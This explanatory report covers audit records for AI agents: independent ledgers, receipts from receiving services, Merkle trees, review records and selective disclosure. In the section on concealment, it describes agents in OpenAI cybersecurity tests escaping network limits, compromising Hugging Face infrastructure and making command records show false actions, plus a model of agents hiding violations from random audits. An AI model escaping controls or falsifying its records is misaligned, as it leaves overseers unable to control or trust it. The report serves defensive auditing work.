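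In an earlier test, the rules caught 109 of 115 alterations, but they also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. That number fell to one after the researchers added exceptions. They wrote some of these after reading the records, which makes the false-alarm rate harder to interpret and the later test better evidence. The researchers also gave an attacking model the rules and the ledger. It found one gap, which let through 35 invented entries. After the researchers repaired it, all 50 of the model's further attempts failed, although the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

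The ledger also has gaps. In one experiment, the researchers changed the output of a failing test before it reached the model or the log, so the ledger's copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result. But the other part of the ledger had recorded that the test program ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so for that output the ledger has only the program's success or error code.

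The operator could also rewrite the ledger. To test for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could ask for the same copies if the provider keeps them. Without an outside copy, the ledger protects against a faulty harness but not a dishonest operator.

All of these runs were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to agents that send emails or make payments. The ledger also raises a privacy problem. It had to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, and it repeats most of their contents, including any passwords and personal data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the firm's email policy, these are the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the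 sending program. Auditors cannot use such a narrow record to answer questions that nobody thought of when choosing the fields.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The agent team does not control the firm's gateway, but the gateway still belongs to the firm. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request writes the record. Sello distinguishes the agent's owner, on whose behalf the agent acts, from the operator, which may be a separate hosting company. A receipt is created in five steps.

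1. The agent presents its authorisation token to the service. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from substituting a different key.
2. The service checks the token, then performs the action or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
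5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, whose operator cannot change old entries without detection. The log returns a proof that it has included the receipt.

The owner later hashes the token, asks the log for every receipt marked with that hash, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts the contents. The agent and its operator never have the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. Outsiders can see the token's hash and which service signed a receipt, but not what the agent did.

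Someone who steals a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Sello therefore relies on when the log added the receipt, and owners reject any receipt added after the service's key was revoked. Forgeries added to the log between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

Sello suits an owner who distrusts the company hosting the agent. It helps less when the owner is being audited, as the firm would be, because the owner holds the decryption key and chooses which receipts to show. An auditor who knew the token's hash could count the matching receipts in the public log and ask to see them all, but this would not uncover receipts for a token the firm never mentioned.

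If an agent acts without calling a participating service, no receipt exists, and the owner cannot tell whether the agent acted or did nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and mentions regular "heartbeat" receipts as a possible remedy, but does not specify how they would work.

A log operator could also withhold receipts after a service has published them. If the operator returned only ten of twenty receipts, all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several independent logs. A third option is a signed statement from the log that its answer is complete, but Sello does not yet support this.

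A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. If a real action would have involved several services, missing receipts from the others are a warning sign but not proof. Sello needs at least one of the services to be honest.

Adoption may be the hardest problem. Services would have to issue receipts mainly for other people's benefit, and Figuera describes adoption in 2026 as "zero". Computing overhead is unlikely to be the reason. In a test on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and each receipt was under half a kilobyte. The test used a simulated log, so it left out network delays. Services currently have little reason to issue receipts voluntarily, though a large customer or a regulator could perhaps require them.

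### Linking records across organisations

Independent records are useful only if the auditor can tell which entries concern the same action. In the firm's case, the agent's entry for tx-31 lacks the identifier that should link it to the other logs. Even if the grant log had survived, the auditor would have had to match the entries by recipient, attachment and time.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common way to make these links. Their document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in May 2026, and that version expired on 19 November. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. They pass along a shared "audit context", which contains a trace identifier, references to earlier events and the identities of the party acting and the party it acts for.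 The draft defines four types of record:

- Interaction records contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe what happened at the system where the action took effect.
- Delegation records state who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records list each change in permission, such as a grant, a restriction, a withdrawal or an expiry.

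In the earlier example, where agent A delegated a task to agent B, the log of B's call to an outside service left out A. Under the draft, A's delegation record and the service's action record contain the same identifier, so an auditor can follow the task from one to the other. The service has to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. When a task passes to another organisation, the records should be detailed enough for an auditor on one side to understand the transfer without access to the other side's systems. Each organisation could then disclose only the entries for a disputed task.

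The agents carry the identifier from one organisation to the next, so a faulty agent could drop it or attach it to the wrong task. The draft partly addresses this weakness by having services tie each record to the credential the agent used, which gives an auditor a second way to match entries. It also requires the service that collects and signs the records to be logically separate from the agent. It allows one company to run both, but warns that this makes collusion possible. The draft describes an architecture and reports no tests.

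### What recording costs, and what survives without it

Operators may object that recording every action would slow their agents down. Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It checks the call against the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool, its arguments, its output, the time and the decision.

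Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. The delays reported for other prototypes are similarly small, at about 2.7 milliseconds for Rhodes and Kang's system on a simple task and a median below 1.3 milliseconds per action for Zhang's. The systems do different work on different machines, so these figures do not show which is fastest. They also leave out the expense of storing the records and keeping them secure.

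Aegis also wrongly stopped or held 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the agent that made a call, but often not the agents or people further up the chain. If the operator controls Aegis, its log may be incomplete, like any other log the operator writes.

When logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote a piece of text. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which uses a secret key to slightly change the pattern of each agent's word choices. An auditor with the keys can look for these patterns in a finished document. In tests with four to six agents working together, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

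Correct attribution of text to agents fell sharply, to between 21.51 and 24.45 per cent, when the researchers removed every agent identifier. Other methods reached at most 4.17 per cent, so some signal remained, but this accuracy is too low for an auditor to responsibly blame an agent. The operator also has to set up the method before the agents write anything. Even at its best, the method identifies only the author of some text. It cannot show who sent an email or whether anyone approved it, and it cannot repair an altered record.

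### How audits affect concealment

An agent that expects an audit may try to defeat it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) recounts that many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. An independent investigation found that some agents had developed ways to make a record of their commands show actions other than the ones they took.

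Gans and Holden use an economic model to ask when random audits would deter such behaviour. They start from a standard result about law enforcement: a violation is not worthwhile if the expected penalty, which is the chance of an audit times the penalty, exceeds the gain. If the gain is 10 and one action in a hundred is audited, the penalty must exceed 1,000. People's wealth limits the penalties they can pay, but a developer can write much larger penalties into an agent's training objective, so in principle rare audits could be enough.

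If an agent can try to hide the evidence, the condition in a simplified version of the problem becomes pqS > g, where q is the chance that the evidence survives. If the agent can always erase the evidence, q is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model, but only if the evidence survives concealment and the agents cannot learn in advance what the auditor will examine. Where agents can erase evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or reduce what agents gain from a violation, for example by giving credit for stopping.

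They also find that stronger auditing leads undeterred agents to hide their violations better. Auditing the harness's log more often could therefore make the log look cleaner without improving behaviour as much. The result is theoretical and assumes that agents understand the audit and weigh its penalties, which a trained model may not do consistently. It still gives the firm a reason to fund the gateway's log before funding more frequent reviews of the agent's own log, and to keep the auditor's choice of emails secret until the gateway has recorded them.

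## Evidence of review and acceptance

The firm's records can show that its agent had permission to send email tx-19 and did send it, but they don't show whether a colleague checked it or the partner in charge accepted it. Logs often merge approval, review and acceptance into a single field called "approved". But approval comes before the action, a review may end in an objection, and acceptance commits someone to answer for the result. Someone can accept work that nobody reviewed or that a reviewer objected to, so an auditor needs a separate record of each event.

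US rules for electronic records in the drug industry already require this separation. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements* adds that each signature must belong to one individual and never be reassigned, so a click from a shared team account would not comply.

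### Three records of one software change

Suppose the firm uses a coding agent to add the grant check that its gateway lacked when tx-23 went out. The agent proposes a change to the gateway's code, and three parties then leave records.

| Party | What its record contains | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | Hash of the version tested, the tests run and their results | Whether the tests cover the right cases, such as an email with two attachments |
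| Reviewer | Hash of the version read, comments, requested changes and verdict | Whether the change should go live, and who answers for it if it fails |
| Release owner | Hash of the version released, the time, and any conditions or known risks | Whether the owner read the code |

The auditor first compares the three hashes. If the agent edited the code after the reviewer approved it, the hashes differ and the firm has released code that nobody reviewed. A review before release can also come too late to prevent some effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of an agent whose tests call an outside service, or whose commands expose a password, before a reviewer sees anything.

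Linux kernel developers record testing, review and sign-off as tags on each change. According to guidance hosted by Gerrit, "Tested-by" means that a named person tested the change successfully, and "Reviewed-by" means that a named person reviewed it technically and found it acceptable. A third tag, "Signed-off-by", certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this tag and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, sign off personally and take full responsibility. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0. However, the tags are plain text, so an agent could still type one, and the submitter's sign-off does not show that a maintainer decided to include the change.

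Passing automated tests is weak evidence that a reviewer would accept an AI agent's work. The research organisation METR found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted may now be smaller.

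### What a review record should contain

| Field | What to record | What an auditor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Material shown | Hash of exactly what the reviewer saw, with a retrievable copy | Whether the reviewer saw the final version or only a summary |
| Reviewer | Role, and relationship to whoever ran the agent | Whether the reviewer was independent |
| Criteria | Policy version and the questions to answer | Whether the review covered the disputed point |
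| Time | When the review began and ended, and how many others came before it that day | Whether careful reading was possible |
| Objections and changes | Each objection, the response, and the hash of any revised version | Whether the review altered anything |
| Decision | Approve, reject, escalate or unable to judge | Whether a rejection stopped the action |

The first field matters because reviewers often see only the agent's account of its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart held only two. A hash of the log text would let an auditor establish that this reviewer had relied on the agent's report. The reviewing system must compute the hash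 from what it displayed.

The record should also show whether the reviewer gave a verdict before or after seeing an AI recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

How long a reviewer had a document open is useful mainly for ruling out a careful review. Four seconds is too short to read a 40-page attachment, but ten minutes does not prove that anyone read it. Recording reviewers' behaviour can become workplace surveillance, which is a reason to keep only start and end times and not every mouse movement. An outside auditor may need to know only the reviewer's role, which the operator can prove without revealing their name.

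### What an acceptance record should contain

An acceptance record should identify the person who accepts, their authority to do so, the hash of the accepted result, the reviews behind the decision and any conditions. For example, the firm's release owner might accept the new gateway check for one office until the end of April, and waive a test of how it performs under heavy traffic. The waiver should name the rule it sets aside, the reason, the person who granted it and its expiry date, because a temporary exception without an expiry date can become permanent by default.

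If the owner withdraws acceptance, the system should keep the old entry and add a new one that refers to it. An auditor can then tell what the firm had accepted on any given day. The new entry should also list any effects of the action that remain, because withdrawing acceptance of an email does not retrieve it from the recipient. If nobody makes a decision by the deadline, the record should show "no decision", since silence is not evidence that anyone agreed to answer for the result.

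Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to record such decisions over the life of a model, from its training data to its use in a product. They define three kinds of entry that people write:

- An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout.
- A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control, within a time limit or a limited scope.
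- An attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that the evaluation was complete or that the data licences were in order.

Each entry records who owns the decision, the reason for it, what it applies to, any constraints, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment. A small open-source program prompts people for these details and adds the entries to the same hash chain as the technical events. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators could look up which version was running, who had approved it and what exceptions were in force, without searching through old emails.

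The scheme works well for decisions about a model but not for decisions about an agent's individual actions, because its shared identifiers cover only models, datasets and deployments. For tx-23, the trail could show who approved the agent's deployment and on what conditions, but it would have no entry for a person's decision about that email. Adding an action identifier and a hash of the material shown to that person would close much of this gap. The scheme also has no separate entry for a review, so a reviewer whom the owner overruled might appear only in an attached document. It logs technical rollbacks but has no separate entry for withdrawing an approval. Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of how auditors would use such trails to future research.

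### How carefully people review

A review record can be complete even if the review was careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions.

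To test how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used the study to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. But even if real users blocked three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still let most of them through.

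An auditor also has to find out whether a person saw a request. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A log entry marked "allowed" could therefore come from a person's click, a standing rule or a classifier, and the record should show which.

People without software backgrounds did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people decided on each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had given the agent. They approved those seven 40.3 per cent of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Approval depended on the stakes, as 88 per cent allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21 per cent allowed a public post about their travels. Some of these approvals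 may not have been mistakes, because a person can want travel insurance without having asked for it. In a second group, a model referred all seven actions to the participants, who approved them 46 per cent of the time. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence of a good review.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but participants across the studies often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process, which reviewers also see in a detailed log.

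*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review. Of the changes with a recorded review, 59 per cent had been reviewed only by AI. A developer may have read the code elsewhere, so a missing record does not prove that nobody reviewed it.

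The results are different when the comparison covers only projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes. In those projects, by the study's counts, at least one person reviewed about 30 per cent of the AI-written changes and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. An auditor who counted every human comment as a review would overstate how much checking took place. Even the comments that the researchers classed as human review included short remarks such as "thanks".

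Other findings are more favourable to reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes merged without review was falling. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the share was 69 per cent for changes to tests but 25 per cent for bug fixes, so developers may be saving their attention for riskier work.

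### When the reviewer is another AI system

AI reviewers do not tire after 50 requests, but they may make the same mistakes as the agent they check. Two reviewers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will both miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but the full 20 per cent if they have identical blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family have nearly identical blind spots because they share training data and design. It also points out that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check code against itself, not against what the user wanted.

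Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review by a different model catches more errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by one AI model. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer and not from independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model. Hiding from the reviewer the conversation that had produced the work made no significant difference. Song also cites research by Kim and colleagues which found that, on one set of tests, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

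Coming from a different company is therefore not enough to establish a reviewer's independence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found a clearly independent checker in only 4 of the 63 papers and public documents it examined, though the systems described may have controls that these sources omit. The paper recommends reporting who or what the checker is, what evidence it uses, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when the check fails.

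In the firm's case, a second model that read only the agent's log would have found Alvarez's click for tx-23 and might have let the email through. A simple program that read the authorisation server's log would have found no grant. For this question, giving the checker separate evidence matters more than using a separate model. The checker also needs the power to stop the email, not just to object to it.

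The operator should also report how often the checker passes faulty work and how often it rejects correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. If a checker rejects more than half of correct work, staff will probably learn to override it, and an auditor should look at how often they do.

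In one of Song's runs of same-model reviews, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, so excluded the run. Song had not kept the model's raw output for any of the same-model reviews. An operator should also save that output, the instructions the reviewer received and the exact model version the provider reports using.

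### Whether more records lead to more care

Reviewers could treat all these fields as another form to click through. The evidence partly supports this objection, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as requests accumulated, and a longer form for each request would probably make that worse. The remedy is to ask for fewer reviews and place them before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. Low-risk actions can go through automated checks that leave their own records.

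Some evidence also suggests that formal requirements and careful review go together. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking project policies on AI contributions to more extensive review discussions. These policies generally require disclosure and human accountability. This is only a correlation, and careful projects may be more likely to adopt such policies.

A better answer is to test the reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. An operator could test reviewers by occasionally planting a request that breaks the rules, as Anthropic did, and ensuring that approving it has no effect. The share of planted requests that reviewers catch is much better evidence of care than the number of approvals they sign, and it would help an auditor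 decide how much weight to give the rest of the review log. The operator should commit to the list of planted requests beforehand and disclose it afterwards, because otherwise it could pass off a real failure as a test.

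## Sealing records and disclosing only parts of them

An operator can publish one hash of a short list of planted requests so that any later change to the list can be detected. A single hash would also make changes to a month of email records detectable, but an auditor could check it only by receiving the whole file, and the firm may have to prove one entry without disclosing thousands of others. Merkle trees solve this problem, and they are easiest to understand as an improvement on the hash chain.

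### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Suppose the firm's mail gateway records four deliveries, r₁ to r₄, for tx-19, tx-23, tx-31 and a later email, tx-40. In a hash chain, every record after the first contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that uses this formula:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function whose output is always 32 bytes long. Before hashing, the software puts each record into a standard layout, so a stray space cannot change the result.

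If someone later replaces the recipient in r₂, the hash of r₂ no longer matches the one stored in r₃. Correcting r₃ changes its hash, so r₄ must be corrected too, which changes the hash of r₄. Anyone who controls the whole file can make these corrections instantly. Only someone who has a copy of the latest hash from before the change can then detect it.

A hash chain is also poorly suited to partial disclosure. To prove that the first record belongs to a chain of 4,096, the firm has to hand over the other 4,095, because the auditor needs each record to compute the next hash.

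A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs instead. The usual formulas come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates:

- leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)
- node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins data end to end. The marker bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a node as a record. For the gateway's four records, with leaves L₁ to L₄, the tree is:

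- A = H(0x01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
- B = H(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)

To prove that tx-31 is in the set, the firm gives the auditor r₃, L₄ and A. The auditor hashes r₃ to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get B, and combines A with B to get a root. If this matches the root the firm published earlier, r₃ was in the set. The firm has revealed two hashes and none of the other records. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof.

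Each additional hash doubles the number of records that the proof can cover. A proof for one record among 4,096 (2¹²) therefore takes 12 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 384 bytes. For about a million records, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The number of records in a real log is rarely a power of two. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) follows the Certificate Transparency rule, which splits the list of records at the largest power of two below its length. With five records, the first four form one branch and the fifth forms the other, so the fifth record's proof needs only one hash. Software that pads the tree to eight places would require three hashes and reject this correct proof, so the auditor and the operator have to use the same rule.

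### What an outside checkpoint adds

Deleting a record from the middle of a chain breaks a link, but deleting the newest records leaves every remaining link and signature valid. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the record an operator wants to hide is usually recent. The remedy is to keep a signed checkpoint, containing the number of records and the latest hash, where the operator cannot rewrite it. Without a checkpoint, Farley's draft allows a checker to report that the records are intact but not that the set is complete.

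Sharif puts a similar summary inside the log. The last record of a session contains a hash that covers all the earlier records, and it should also say how many there are. But a session that crashes has no such record until a monitoring system adds a substitute. An operator could therefore delete the end of a session and blame a crash, unless an outside party already held a checkpoint covering some of the deleted records.

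The firm can rewrite an entry unnoticed until it lodges the next checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints give it up to an hour to do so. In tx-31, the firm lost an hour of its grant log. With a checkpoint, the auditor could have established how many grants were missing and tested any backup copy that turned up. The checkpoint could not have restored the missing entries, and no checkpoint can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

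A transparency log, such as the one Sello relies on, goes further than a private copy of the latest hash. It is a public, append-only Merkle tree, usually run by a third party. The operator signs the root at intervals and can prove that each new version contains the old one. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is H(0x01 ‖ old root ‖ C), where C is the hash of the subtree containing entries five to eight. Anyone with the old root can request C, recompute the new root and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

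A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, one containing tx-23 and one without it, and show them to different people. Each tree would pass every check. Farley acknowledges that nothing in the draft detects this and points to two defences. Auditors can compare the roots they have received, since two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Independent organisations, called witnesses, can also check each new root against the last and add their own signatures. An auditor who accepts only roots with several witness signatures can be misled only if enough witnesses collude or lose control of their keys.

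Farley also describes a working trial that submits receipts to Rekor, a public transparency log hosted by the Linux Foundation. Rekor's timestamp makes it harder to backdate a receipt. For confidential work, the firm should publish only a Merkle root, because a public log is designed to keep entries permanently. If it published each entry separately, outsiders could see when its agent was active, though not what it did.

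### Revealing single fields

An inclusion proof for tx-31 keeps the other emails closed, but the auditor still receives the whole record of tx-31. The gateway can avoid this by sealing each field separately:

1. It draws a random value, called a salt, for each field. Farley's draft requires at least 16 bytes and recommends 32.
2. It hashes the field's name, salt and value together.
3. It signs the list of hashes, or the root of a Merkle tree built over them.
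4. When the audit begins, the firm gives the auditor the name, value and salt of each field it chooses to reveal.
5. The auditor recomputes those hashes and checks that the gateway signed them.

The hash includes the field's name so that the firm cannot present an address from the "reply-to" field as the recipient. Each field needs its own salt because the auditor learns the salt of every field the firm reveals. If a hidden subject line shared a salt with a revealed recipient, the auditor could hash likely subject lines until one matched.

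For policy P-7, the firm would open only the fields that the decision rule needs and keep the subject line and the body closed.

### Signed tokens and unlinkable signatures

SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), published by the IETF as RFC 9901, packages these steps in a signed token. It uses a flat list of salted hashes instead of a tree, and Farley recommends it where a tree is unnecessary. For a record of ten fields, the list takes 320 bytes before encoding. A tree needs up to four hashes, or 128 bytes, for each field revealed, so it saves little space once the firm reveals two or three fields. Trees are worthwhile for sets of thousands of items.

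Every copy of an SD-JWT carries the same signature and hashes. If the firm shows an email's recipient to one auditor and its subject line to another, the auditors can tell that they hold parts of the same record and can combine them.

BBS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoids this. The issuer signs all the fields together, and the holder never shows that signature. For each disclosure, the holder's software computes a fresh proof that a valid signature covers the revealed fields. Comparing two such proofs does not link them, even with the issuer's help.

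| | SD-JWT | BBS |
|---|---|---|
| What the issuer signs | A list of salted hashes | All the field values, in one short signature |
| What the auditor receives | The signed list, with the chosen values and their salts | The chosen values and a fresh proof |
| Whether two auditors can link their copies | Yes, by the signature or the hashes | Only if the revealed values identify the record |
| Cryptography needed | Ordinary hashing and signing | Specialised elliptic-curve operations |
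| Change needed to resist quantum computers | A different signature algorithm | A different scheme |

SD-JWT seems better suited to the firm's email records, because an auditor usually wants to link records of the same action and ordinary software can check the token. BBS is more useful for facts about people, who may have to prove the same thing to many auditors over the years.

### Proving a role without giving a name

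Suppose the firm requires a qualified lawyer from outside the agent's team to review each batch of documents, and the reviewers don't want their names in an outside audit. The firm's personnel system issues each reviewer a signed credential containing their name, staff number, role and team, and the credential's expiry date. After a review, the reviewer's software reveals only the role, team and expiry date. The auditor checks the personnel system's signature and learns that a lawyer from another team did the review.

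The disclosure must also be tied to the specific review, or the firm could copy it onto reviews that nobody carried out. With SD-JWT, the reviewer signs the hash of the review record using a personal key named in the credential. With BBS, the software includes that hash when it computes the proof. In both cases, the auditor can detect a disclosure copied from another review.

Because BBS proofs are unlinkable, an auditor can't tell whether two fresh proofs of the role "lawyer" came from the same person. The auditor therefore can't confirm that two different reviewers took part, if policy requires it, or count how many reviews one person completed that day. Extensions to BBS support pseudonyms that stay the same within one audit and change for the next, which would solve both problems provided that each person can obtain only one credential.

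Hiding the lawyer's name gives little privacy if only one lawyer in the other team handles such matters. The credential is only as reliable as its issuer, which in this example is the firm. A professional body that certified the lawyer's qualification would be more independent than the firm, but it wouldn't know which team the lawyer worked in.

### How partial disclosure fails

Partial disclosure fails if a format leaves out the salts. Sharif's draft does this when it replaces an agent's inputs, outputs and tool parameters with SHA-256 hashes. The draft also defines a "content fingerprint" of the full action and states that nobody can reverse it to recover the data. The hash itself can't be reversed, but an attacker can hash guesses and look for a match. If an agent may refund up to $25, there are 2,500 possible amounts in whole cents, so a shop with 10,000 customers has 25 million combinations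 of customer and amount. An ordinary computer could probably try them all in under a minute. A long letter is much harder to guess, but anyone with a copy could confirm that the agent had handled it.

When a person asks for erasure, Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the fingerprint, so someone who guessed the erased content correctly could still confirm it. The draft also instructs operators to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form", but this does not settle whether the law counts such a hash as personal data.

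Another weakness of tombstones is that nobody can verify them with the original signature they keep, because it covered the deleted content. Checkers will still accept the break in the chain because the tombstone stores the original record's hash. Someone with access to the log could therefore replace the record of tx-23 with a tombstone that cites a data-protection request. A signature on the tombstone from a party outside the agent's team would make this harder.

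If fields are salted before they are hashed, the firm can erase personal data without breaking the seal. It deletes the value and the salt but keeps the signed hash, which cannot be used to guess the value without the salt. A dishonest firm could delete salts to hide evidence, so an auditor should treat a required field that the firm cannot open as missing evidence. Any claim that depends on that field is then undecidable unless another record settles it.

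Unhashed fields can also reveal what the hashes hide. Farley's receipts must not contain prompts or tool arguments, yet one optional field gives the size of the hidden data and may include its first 256 characters. In an email, those will often contain the recipient's name. Another type of receipt conceals a company's budget by showing only whether spending is below 25 per cent, from 25 to 75 per cent, or higher, but it also shows the exact amount of each purchase. Someone who sees every receipt, and sees spending leave the lowest band when it reaches $5,000, can work out that the budget is about $20,000. The receipt omits the company's name but carries a fixed issuer identifier, so two sellers could compare receipts and recognise the same customer.

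A firm can also mislead the auditor without any technical skill by choosing which records to reveal. If it opens 50 compliant emails out of 4,096, all 50 inclusion proofs will verify, but the auditor will learn nothing about the other 4,046. The auditor should therefore pick the records, for example at random, after the firm has fixed the root. The firm can also open one harmless field in every record, such as whether the email went outside the firm, so that the auditor can count how many records the claim should cover.

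The same selection can happen within a record. A firm might disclose the field that shows an approval but hide the timestamp that would reveal the approval came after the email. Before seeing any of the fields, the auditor should list the ones the policy requires. Farley applies a similar rule to the evidence behind a decision: an operator may withhold a whole entry but may not show that a check was "satisfied" while hiding who carried it out.

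Proving that a record is missing from a log is harder than proving that it is there. If a client asks whether the agent ever wrote to a certain address, inclusion proofs cannot establish that it didn't. Sorting the tree by recipient can help, because the firm can then open the two neighbouring entries that the address would fall between. But the firm built the tree and could have put an entry in the wrong place, so the auditor also needs evidence that the whole tree is sorted correctly.

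### Matching two logs without exchanging them

When two organisations log the same actions, checking each log against the other can reveal missing entries, but neither organisation may want to share its log with the other. Suppose the firm's agent uploads documents to a client portal run by another company. An auditor wants to know whether the two logs match for March, but both contain confidential entries about other matters.

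A keyed hash is the simpler solution. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can compute hashes or test guesses. The firm and the portal agree on a key k and compute a tag for every upload:

tag = HMAC(k, upload identifier ‖ document hash)

The firm and the portal that receives its uploads use the same key to compute a tag for each upload in their logs with HMAC, a standard way to build a keyed hash. Both companies send their tags to the auditor, who doesn't have the key. If the firm sends 400 tags, the portal sends 402 and 400 of them match, two uploads are missing from the firm's log. The portal then shows the auditor only those two entries.

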